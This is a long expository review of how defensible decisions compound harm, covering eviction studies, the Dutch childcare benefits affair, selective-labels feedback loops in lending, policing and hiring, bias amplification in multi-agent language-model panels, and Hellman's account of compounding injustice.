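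The researchers used the random assignment of cases to courtrooms in New York City and in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Some judges order more evictions than others. Suppose one judge orders eviction in 60% of cases and another in 50%, and the share of tenants who later stay in a homeless shelter is 0.34 percentage points higher for the stricter judge. The two groups of tenants are otherwise alike, so the extra evictions must have caused the extra stays. Dividing 0.34 by the 10-point difference in eviction rates (0.34 / 0.10) implies that an eviction order raises a tenant's chance of a shelter stay by 3.4 percentage points. The figures for the two judges are invented, but 3.4 points is the study's actual estimate for the first year, more than three times the rate among tenants who avoided an order.

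Eviction also reduced earnings by 8% in the first year and 14% in the second, though employment barely changed. The loss came mostly in those two years, and women and Black tenants bore most of it.

The effect on credit, by contrast, grew over time. Collinson and colleagues combined credit scores, unpaid bills and access to loans into one index of financial health. An eviction order lowered this index by about 0.1 standard deviations in the first two years, 0.21 in years three and four, and 0.26 in years five and six. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a gap that keeps growing after the event that caused it.

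It is not clear how much of this growth is due to scoring systems, because the study measures all the effects of an eviction order together. An order forces a family to move, which is expensive, and may come with a court order to pay the overdue rent. During the years studied, it could also appear on the tenant's credit report. Both groups of tenants also had an eviction filing on record, so the comparison leaves out whatever harm the filing alone does when a later landlord finds it. The estimates apply only to borderline cases, where judges might disagree.

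Together with the bankruptcy results, this suggests that carry-over is strongest when the later decision concerns the same kind of risk as the earlier one. Financial trouble leads to more of it, partly because lenders have good reason to consider it. The effect of credit records on employment looks much weaker, at least in the United States and for old records. Many of the individual stories come from tenant screening, but there is no comparable study of what happens there when a record disappears.

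### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a single public body, the tax authority, ran most of a chain of decisions. It pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and works out afterwards what they were entitled to. During the 2010s, it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, often as suspected fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The decisions in the chain differed greatly in how defensible they were, though people often cite the affair as an example of the harm algorithms can do.

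The chain could begin with the risk model the authority introduced in 2013. The model was trained on past applications and gave each new one a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Using a model to decide which applications a limited number of officials should check is reasonable in itself. But for several years the model also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Some foreign parents needed a residence permit to qualify for the allowance, but the tax authority could have checked for the permit directly.

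Many parents came to officials' attention without the model. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes treated all its customers as suspects, which was not defensible. In 2014, they stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used a single agency.

During the inspection that followed, officials asked parents for contracts and proof of payment, which is an ordinary way to protect public money. But they often stopped the allowance before they had finished checking, and did not always tell parents which documents were missing.

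The demand for repayment is the hardest link to classify. Suppose a parent had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share of the childcare costs. The authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It argued that the law left it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed itself, ruling that the authority could consider the circumstances and ask for less. Until then, an official who applied the rule was following settled law, but the rule was harsh enough to ruin a family even if no other system harmed them.

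Parents who owed such sums needed time to pay. The authority offered payment plans, but not to anyone whose file was labelled "intent or gross negligence". It also refused to cooperate when people with this label tried to settle their debts with all their creditors together. A creditor can fairly refuse easy terms to someone who has cheated it, but officials often applied the label without evidence that the parent had meant to cheat. The authority also kept a separate list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, and being on it could lead to the same refusals. The Data Protection Authority found that list unlawful too.

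The last link best fits the idea of reasonable decisions that compound. An official handling requests for debt relief could see a fraud label and apply a sensible rule about fraud without knowing how little evidence supported the label. Most of the harm, though, started with steps that were wrong in themselves. Without the citizenship input, the all-or-nothing repayments and the unproven labels, the parent in the example would have faced an inspection, a much smaller bill and a plan for paying it.

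## How do feedback loops keep an early mistake alive?

A fraud label in the Dutch tax authority's files harmed the parent it described. A feedback loop can also harm strangers who resemble her.

A lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan never sees the repayments that would have shown the mistake. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, a label being the outcome that a model learns to predict. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and others formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers have long studied a version of it as verification bias. Doctors give only some patients the definitive test, so nobody knows how many of the others have the disease. Similarly, Pymetrics' hiring models learned from an employer's current staff, so they could not learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

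### Ten trial loans

A lender might serve a group only if it estimates that at least 80% of the group's members repay. Suppose the true rate is 85%, so the lender should serve them, but it doesn't know the rate and makes ten trial loans to estimate it. There is an 18% chance that seven or fewer borrowers repay, in which case the estimate falls below 80% and the lender stops lending to the group. It then gets no new repayment data, so it never corrects its estimate.

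The lender can also make the opposite mistake and approve a group that it should have rejected. A group whose true repayment rate is only 75% has a 53% chance of passing the same trial, but the lender then keeps lending to the group, sees the defaults, and corrects the mistake.

Now add a second lender with the same rule. If each makes its own ten trial loans, both stop with probability 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. If they pool their twenty loans and share one estimate, both stop with probability 17%. Pooling makes each lender slightly less likely to be wrong, but it makes the group more than five times as likely to have no lender at all. (Separate trials have a cost too. At least one of the two lenders stops 33% of the time, which leaves borrowers with less choice.)

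Retraining on fresh data may not help, because the fresh data have the same gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Applicants come in two types, with nine in ten belonging to the first, and all of them would repay. The lender's model is so simple that it can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. If trained on everyone, it would score both types equally and accept them all. But if the lender starts by accepting only the second type, its records contain only that type, all of whom repay. Retraining then raises the second type's score and lowers the first's as far as the model allows.

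Valdrighi and his co-authors propose that the lender estimate a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, based on similar people it has accepted, and then train its model against the worst case in that range. In a simulation of 400 lending rounds with 100,000 applicants each, their method did almost as well as a lender that could see every outcome, and it produced a model closer to that lender's than retraining on accepted applicants did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than ordinary retraining. However, the lender must know how sharply repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. It cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, so it would have to accept a few people at random.

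A fairness check that uses only accepted people can also mislead. If a lender accepts only the safest applicants from two groups, its borrowers from each group might repay equally often. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this does not show that the groups as a whole are equally qualified.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball is a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball is one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more records therefore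 gets more patrols, which produce more records.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, rather than converging to 50%. With one ball of each colour at the start, every possible split is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black, A's share will probably settle somewhere between 50% and 70%.

If the rates differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If the police never discard old records, B's records have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A's records to B's halves.

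Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when the system deletes old records sooner. The researchers simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The first area had 57% of the two areas' drug crime, so it should have had 57% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

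Crime reports from residents are a partial safeguard, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the Oakland example, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't. The assumption is especially doubtful for drug use, which often has no victim to call the police.

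Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. If 900 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either area, they find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps about 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves nine from each, in line with the areas' equal crime rates. In simulations, the same filter also worked on the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing system. PredPol's predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct rate.

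### When a loan changes the borrower

A decision can also change the people it concerns. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so lending decisions affect who qualifies for later loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to examine whether fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect.

In an example with invented numbers, a bank earns $1 from each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. Repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 100, so a borrower's score rises on average if her chance of repaying is above 67%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

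| Members who get a loan | Expected total change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20 | +700 |
| 50 | +1,075 |
| 70 | +275 |
| 80 | −125 |

With no rule, the bank makes 20 loans to the group. A rule that raises the number to 50 helps the group, because the extra borrowers gain even though the bank loses money on them. At 70 loans, the group gains less than it would have with no rule, and at 80 its scores fall.

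Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity, here meaning equal lending rates, and equal opportunity can cause the disadvantaged group's average credit score to rise, stagnate or fall. The risk of a fall is greatest when the group is small, because the bank then meets the rule mostly by lending more to that group rather than by changing its lending to the majority. Equal opportunity can also result in fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than if the bank only maximized profit. In this model, a bank with no fairness rule never lowers the group's average score, as long as the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repaid loan is higher for the bank than for the borrower.

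These results assume that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. If it underestimates that chance for the disadvantaged group, as the unlucky lender did after its ten trial loans, it lends the group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also looked only one round ahead and assumed that a refusal leaves a credit score unchanged. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a refused applicant may try other lenders, whose credit checks each lower her score a little further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it small compared with the effect of a default.

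### Several learners and one population

Most early models of feedback had a single decision-maker, but in practice one lender's rule affects another lender's data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank that raises its threshold, which sends more applicants to other banks.

If two lenders use different rules, one will sometimes accept a person whom the other would refuse, and her repayment record then shows whether refusing her would have been a mistake. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses such disagreements to train models that apply to the whole population, although recovering the exact error rate requires very strong assumptions. If every lender used the same rule, there would be no such disagreements, and the rule's mistakes could go undiscovered.

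Sharing data differs from sharing a rule, and it may be less harmful than the two-lender example suggests. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of unprejudiced firms that each hire one worker and share all their hiring records. The two groups of workers are equally skilled, but firms have to learn how to interpret each group's qualifications. If early data happen to make the minority look weak, firms hire from the majority and learn nothing more about the minority. This problem fades with time if the groups are the same size, but it can last indefinitely if they are not, because a small, underrated group rarely has the candidate who looks best. Yet sharing fewer records would make things worse, since a firm that hires one person can learn almost nothing alone. Pooling does the most harm when each organisation already has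 enough data to make a reasonable judgement and the pool is still small enough to be badly wrong.

In another group of models, people choose which service to use. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) found that several services can do better than one, because each ends up serving a different part of the population. But in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), Narang, Dean and colleagues assume that people often stay with a favourite service out of habit. Each service then improves for its existing users and may get worse for everyone else, who have even less reason to try it. They prove that a service can make excellent predictions for its own users and arbitrarily bad ones for the population as a whole, even when a model that works well for everyone exists.

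Narang and colleagues suggest that services query one another's models and learn from the answers. This works if a known market leader, or most of the other services, already predicts well for the whole population. It would not help a lender whose competitors had all wrongly given up on the same group. The more hopeful result from 2022 also depends on people being able to move to the service that suits them best, but job seekers and borrowers cannot choose who accepts them.

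### Screens that look for surprises

An organisation can break the loop by sometimes accepting people it is unsure about. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screen that does this. It estimates each applicant's chance of success, as an ordinary screen does, but raises the estimate more when the model has seen few similar people. If the applicants it selects this way do badly, the model becomes less uncertain about people like them, and later applicants from that group get a smaller increase.

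The same idea would help the lender with ten trial loans. If seven borrowers repay, the estimated repayment rate is 70%. Adding one standard error, a usual measure of uncertainty, raises it to about 84%, so the lender keeps lending. The lender now stops only if six or fewer borrowers repay, which lowers the chance of stopping from 18% to 5%.

Li and colleagues tested their screen on past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared it with the company's recruiters and with an ordinary algorithm that also kept retraining.

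| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's, but both did far better than the recruiters. The exploring algorithm increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees even without data on applicants' race.

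The selective labels problem affects this test too. The company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose, so the researchers inferred their results from similar applicants. Two other methods, including a comparison of strict and lenient recruiters who were randomly assigned to applicants, supported the same conclusion. The main measure of success was whether the company hired someone, which could reflect its interviewers' prejudices as well as the applicant's ability. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired.

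Exploration is riskier for a lender, because a bad loan costs much more than a wasted interview. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting how far below the usual threshold the lender may go and how often it does so.

### Loops in the field

Models and simulations provide most of the evidence for these loops. The best field evidence concerns human managers. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2022) studied records on more than a million workers and 27,000 managers at a large US retailer. They counted a hire as a good experience if the person stayed at least a year, and as a bad one if the person left or was fired within three months.

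Managers who had an early bad experience with a Black worker hired fewer Black workers afterwards, and the decline persisted. The effects of early good experiences, and of bad ones with White workers, faded sooner. Selective labels would produce this pattern, because a manager who stops hiring from a group gets no chance to revise her opinion of it. In *Experience-Based Discrimination*, Lepage (2024) found support for the same mechanism in an experimental labour market.

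Managers seemed to learn little from hires in other departments of the same store, so one manager's bad luck with hires mostly affected her own later hiring. A single hiring model for the whole company would be less likely to be misled by a few bad hires, but its mistakes would affect every department.

The field evidence on policing is less clear. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest data from a randomized trial in Los Angeles and found no statistically significant evidence of racial bias, as CPO Magazine reported. Their result calls for some caution because Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the model behind PredPol. Comparing arrests also does not show whether those arrests led to more patrols. The Markup (2021) examined real PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties, but predictions alone cannot show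 this either. In a simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of sending patrols to known hotspots, but that its bias usually grew faster.

Whether a feedback loop corrects itself may depend on whether successes or failures get noticed. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) compare jobs that reveal successes, such as high-stakes sales, with jobs that reveal failures, such as flying a plane. In their model, an employer with one task and two workers believes the first is very slightly more likely to be good. If the job reveals successes, each day without one lowers the employer's opinion of the first worker, and the second soon gets a turn. If it reveals failures, each day without one raises the employer's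 opinion of the first worker, who keeps the task until something goes wrong. If both workers have about a 50% chance of being good, and good workers never fail, the second worker has about a 50% chance of never getting a turn.

The gap between groups widens as jobs become scarcer, and flexible wages do not remove it. Lending seems more like flying a plane than like sales, because a default stands out more than a routine repayment.

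## Do language-model agents working together add to the bias of each?

The lenders and employers in the last section affected one another only through the data and people they left behind. In some newer systems, several language-model agents interact within a single decision. Each agent is a copy of a language model with a role and a set of instructions. The agents assess the same application, read one another's opinions and revise their own before the system gives an answer. Developers hope that a group will catch mistakes that one model would miss, but the agents could also reinforce one another's mistakes.

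### How a panel of agents reaches a decision

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a panel of this kind for hiring. Four evaluators compare a résumé with a job description, one each for subject knowledge, experience, impact and operational readiness. In the basic version, all four are copies of one model with different instructions. In each round, every evaluator gives a score from 1 (strong no-hire) to 5 (strong hire) and explains it. An orchestrator, which coordinates the agents, then sends all four scores and explanations to the whole panel for the next round. After five rounds, the average score is the panel's verdict.

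Here the orchestrator only passes messages on, but it can do more. In the researchers' version for scientific peer review, one agent summarises the discussion between rounds and another writes the author's reply to the reviewers.

In the chains of separate systems described earlier, one system receives at most a trace of another's decision, such as a lower credit score. Agents on a panel read each other's full arguments, and can adopt them, several times within one decision. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) puts similar models that fail together in the same risk category as autonomous agents that fail together, although the causes can be quite different.

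A panel usually belongs to one organisation, which can test it as a whole. An applicant harmed by its bias also loses only one job, unless other employers' panels are biased in the same way or its decision ends up in a record that others use.

### Three measures of growing agreement

Ganesh and colleagues use the word homogenization for agents coming to behave alike, and they measure it in three ways:

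- Conformity occurs when the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization occurs when the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- Inertia occurs when the average score changes less between two rounds than it did between the previous two.

An example with invented scores shows all three.

| Round | Scores | Average | Variance | Distance from the top of the scale | Change in average |
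|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The researchers tested panels for hiring, peer review and writing software, using 23 single-model and 16 mixed-model setups. In most settings, the variance fell to about half its starting value or less. The last change in the average score was less than about a fifth as large as the first. Polarization was weaker, with a drift of up to half a point in some cases, and weakest in hiring.

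None of these three trends measures bias, so showing harm requires other evidence. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the danger lies in the three occurring together, but a panel that was correctly discovering a strong candidate would show all three as well. In the example, two evaluators might have overlooked an achievement, read about it in a colleague's comments, raised their scores, and then had nothing more to learn.

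In their software test, one agent wrote code in response to 280 prompts designed to invite security flaws, and four others reviewed it over several rounds. The reviews cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers rated as ready to use, certain flaws became more common from round to round, and several of these flaws were the same across models.

### One biased evaluator

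For the hiring test, the researchers took 40 occupations from the US government's jobs website and had a language model write five job descriptions for each, with a matching résumé for every description. They then made 40 variants of each of the 200 résumés, five for each combination of four ethnicities and two genders. The variants of a résumé had the same work history and education and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, one candidate might play lacrosse and golf while another ran track and tutored children at church. Any consistent difference between two variants' scores was therefore due to these details.

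This method comes from *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models one at a time on résumés adapted to Singapore. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, even though the résumés contained no names.

Ganesh and colleagues instructed one of the four evaluators to lean towards stereotyped hiring outcomes for two rounds, then restored its normal instructions. The other evaluators' scores soon showed the same bias, which persisted after the biased instructions were removed. In further tests with one model, more bias remained when the biased evaluator had been active for longer. A biased evaluator also influenced the final result far more in early rounds than in late ones.

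The bias probably persisted after the researchers removed the instructions because the other evaluators had already read the slanted comments and written their own opinions in response. A human committee might behave the same way, but the study includes no human panel for comparison. It also plots the size of the bias without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how many hiring decisions would change.

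The résumés made biased evaluations more likely. The researchers asked for candidates who fell short of the stated experience and lacked one useful skill, which left the evaluators plenty of room for judgement. Ethnicity and gender were also unusually easy to infer from the personal details, since another language model guessed both correctly for every candidate. Most importantly, the test shows that a panel can spread a bias that someone puts into it, but not that a panel of ordinary evaluators would create one.

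In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) found a similar effect in groups of agents that exchanged opinions as text. A small share of agents with fixed, extreme views significantly shifted the views of the rest.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the effects of several biased agents simply add up or exceed their sum. Their system predicted whether students would pass a course. One agent described patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a third acted as judge when that prediction disagreed with a conventional statistical model. The researchers told some or all of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases, then measured how far the gap between the predicted failure rates of male and female students moved in the intended direction.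 The table gives the results for a mathematics course, in percentage points.

| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the separate effects. In these figures, the combined effect was larger than the sum for only two of the five models, and only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. For the other three, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. The models also differ so much that results from one may be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.4, for example, barely responded to the biased instructions in most conditions.

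The statistical model limited the damage. When only the predicting agent was biased, the bias had an effect 74% smaller on average than in a system without the statistical model and the judge. The model protected less when the judge was biased too.

### Groups in which nobody plants a bias

The peer review test by Ganesh and colleagues had no biased agent. Three reviewers, with the outlooks of a pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist, scored 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Over five rounds, the gap between the average scores of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring research areas widened, and the same areas tended to gain or lose regardless of which model did the reviewing.

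An author in a disfavoured area would gain little by submitting to another conference that used a different model. But papers in some areas may have been weaker, and a wider gap could then mean that the reviewers had become better at judging quality. Comparing scores across areas can't distinguish this from bias. The hiring test avoids the problem because its candidates differ only in their personal details.

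A group can also develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five turns and no information about the wider group. For most of the models tested, the whole group was using the same letter after about 15 rounds.

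Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no significant preference. By its third turn, it chose M 56.3% of the time, so a test of first choices alone would have missed the bias. The bias came from how the agents responded to experience. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45% of the time.

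Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models recognise this as a coordination game and may be repeating what their training data say about such games. They showed that most models could identify the game and the best move after a success. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game does not tell an agent which of two equally good letters to choose, and that groups gave up an established letter when enough agents insisted on another. The objection casts doubt on whether the agreement was spontaneous but does much less to explain the preference for particular letters. The bigger limitation for hiring or lending is that the agents were choosing letters rather than people.

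In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave chains of agents 70 scenarios, such as a visa application or an organ transplant. In each scenario, the agents divided a probability among three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent read the reasoning of those before it. On average, the splits became more unequal along the chain. For example, a split of 60/20/20 might become 70/20/10 at the next step. Giving the agents different professions or tasks did not prevent this. In a chain built on one of the models, the final choices tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

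The experiment's design made some of this almost inevitable. The agents had to say who should come first, and their prompts told them to consider age, race and gender, an instruction few employers would give. The main measure also records how strongly the agents preferred someone, whatever the reason. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chain of agents can strengthen an arbitrary preference than that it would discriminate under normal instructions.

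### When discussion reduces bias

The best evidence in favour of discussion comes from Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They formed 20 groups of three different language models. Twelve groups predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether bank customers were high credit risks. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds and almost always agreed by the end. The researchers compared each group's bias with that of each member working alone.

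Working together typically reduced bias on most measures. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. The equal opportunity gap, which here compares men and women who really belonged to the predicted category, fell by a median of 80% on both datasets. In one group, the members had accuracy gaps of 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points when working alone. After each member had drafted an answer and read the others' drafts, the group's gap was 7.7 points.

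Some groups of agents became much more biased. In the most extreme 1% of comparisons, the accuracy gap more than doubled, and the gap in precision (how often a positive prediction was correct) grew about tenfold on the income data. These are proportional changes, so a group with a modest gap can show a very large increase over a member whose own gap was close to zero.

In one of the paper's examples of rising bias, the bias rose by one measure but fell sharply by another. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo each had an accuracy gap of about 11 points alone, and the group had a gap of 13.3 after discussion. But the equal opportunity gap, which was 13.1 points for GPT-4.1 alone and 15.1 for Mistral Nemo, fell to 0.3. The income test used only 488 people, so different answers for a handful of them could account for a change of two points.

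The kind of discussion also affects bias. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, gave agents questions that tempt people to rely on stereotypes, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Some agents were neutral, and others spoke for social groups with conflicting interests. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini avoided a stereotyped answer on one set of questions.

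| Arrangement | Neutral agents | Agents speaking for rival groups |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Four agents cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Four agents debating | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Four agents competing | 86.5% | 26.7% |

A group passed only if all four agents ended with an acceptable answer, a harder test than a single agent faces, so four neutral agents that matched one agent's score did rather well. Two smaller models did worse in cooperating groups than alone, although the stricter test may explain part of the difference. Competition between rival groups did by far the most harm, but an employer would have little reason to set up a hiring panel that way.

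### Why mixing models sometimes helps

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers an explanation for why a slight preference sometimes stays slight and sometimes takes over a group. It borrows a model from physics that describes how magnets align. For a choice between two options, let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In simplified form, the value in the next round is

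m(next) = tanh((c × m + h) / T),

where h is each agent's own leaning, c is the pull of the other agents' choices, and T is the amount of randomness in the agents' answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose h = 0.1 and T = 1. With no pull from the others (c = 0), the agents split 55 to 45. If c is 0.5, the group settles at about 60 to 40. If c is 1.5, it settles at about 95 to 5, although each agent's own leaning is no stronger. The shift to a lopsided split happens when c is about equal to T, and it is more gradual in small groups.

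Experiments with language models broadly matched this. When ten agents built a share portfolio together with little randomness in their answers, they agreed on a heavy bias towards US companies within one or two rounds. More randomness made this less likely. The tendency to conform also differed between models, and the GPT models that Okawa tested showed little of it. Agents may conform partly because of who gave an answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) shows that agents respond differently to the same information depending on whether it came from themselves or from a peer, and proposes hiding who wrote each answer.

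Okawa found that groups of three different models reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of three identical ones. But Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed panels still spread the planted bias in hiring, widened the gaps between research areas, and missed the same software flaws. Running a panel ten times with different random seeds didn't help either. The scores varied, but the same patterns returned.

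These results are compatible, because mixing models weakens a consensus when their leanings differ but can't cancel a leaning they share, and models from different companies share many errors even when they never interact. In the hiring test, the bias also came from comments that every evaluator read, whichever model it used. Okawa added randomness within the discussion, while Ganesh and colleagues repeated whole discussions, each of which could drift in the same direction. Li, Gao and Wang found an intermediate effect. Over four rounds of discussion, their measure of inequality rose to 2.04 times its starting level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

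### Agents that represent different sides

None of these studies followed real applicants through agents belonging to different firms, and no published study has tested a deployed chain of that kind. The closest experiment is in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), where Gao and Jiang gave the employer and the candidate an agent each. The employer's agent saw only the job advertisement, and the candidate's agent saw only the résumé. The agents exchanged questions and evidence until the system decided whether a human should look at the application. Gao and Jiang compared this with the usual method, in which one model reads both documents and decides at once.

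The study used 600 invented pairs of résumés and jobs, a third of them designed to be borderline. The share of borderline applications that passed rose from 4.5% with a single model to 26.2% with the exchange for GPT-5.5, and from 6.5% to 16.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The exchange also rejected a few strong applications that the single model had passed, so it was not simply more lenient.

The two methods chose different people even when Gao and Jiang lowered the single model's threshold so that both passed similar numbers. With GPT-5.5, 43 borderline applications passed all three runs of the single-model method and 36 passed all three runs of the exchange, but only 24 were on both lists. Two employers with the same model could therefore reject rather different people if they used it in different ways. The study didn't examine race or gender, so it can't show whether either method is fairer.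 It also can't isolate the effect of agents talking to each other, because the methods used different scoring rules too.

Some of the extra passes were unreliable. Of 20 applications that had passed consistently only with the exchange, 11 passed all three times when the researchers ran it again, compared with 34 of the 36 that had passed consistently with both methods. This inconsistency can help a borderline candidate who applies to several employers, because she may fail one run and pass the next. She would lose that advantage if a vendor stored her first result and reused it for every employer, as pymetrics did with its game scores.

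## Who is at fault when every decision can be defended?

A woman may be refused a job, a loan and a flat in one month, even though the employer, the lender and the landlord each had a good reason. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them has wronged her. She would also find it hard to sue over the combined harm, because she needs a defendant and no one party made all three decisions.

### Is it wrong to extend an old injustice?

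The law professor Deborah Hellman argues that a decision can be wrong because of what somebody else did earlier. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), she drew the idea from a 1969 case about a paper company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court prohibited the system because it carried past discrimination into the present. The company had itself discriminated earlier, but Hellman's principle also covers decision-makers who had no part in the original wrong.

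Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, builds the argument in four steps:

1. Someone has suffered an injustice, meaning a harm that results from a wrong and not from bad luck.
2. Another person or organisation takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating her in a certain way.
3. The treatment adds to the harm or makes it last longer.
4. The decision-maker then shares responsibility for the extra harm, which counts as a moral reason against the decision.

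Hellman's first example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk charges her more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price, so the abuse now costs her money as well. A more accurate model would not lower her price, because her risk really is higher.

In another example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school did not teach. Although the employer is responding to her skills and not her schooling, Hellman thinks it bears some responsibility, since it chooses its own criteria and knows that some applicants lack skills because of unjust schooling.

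The case of Darnell is closest to a chain of automated decisions. Employers have discriminated against him, so he earns less than he should. A lender worries that judging people by income will pass on this injustice, and switches to a machine-learning model that uses credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and his chances of marrying, and discrimination may have damaged his health, so the new model could pass on the same injustice.

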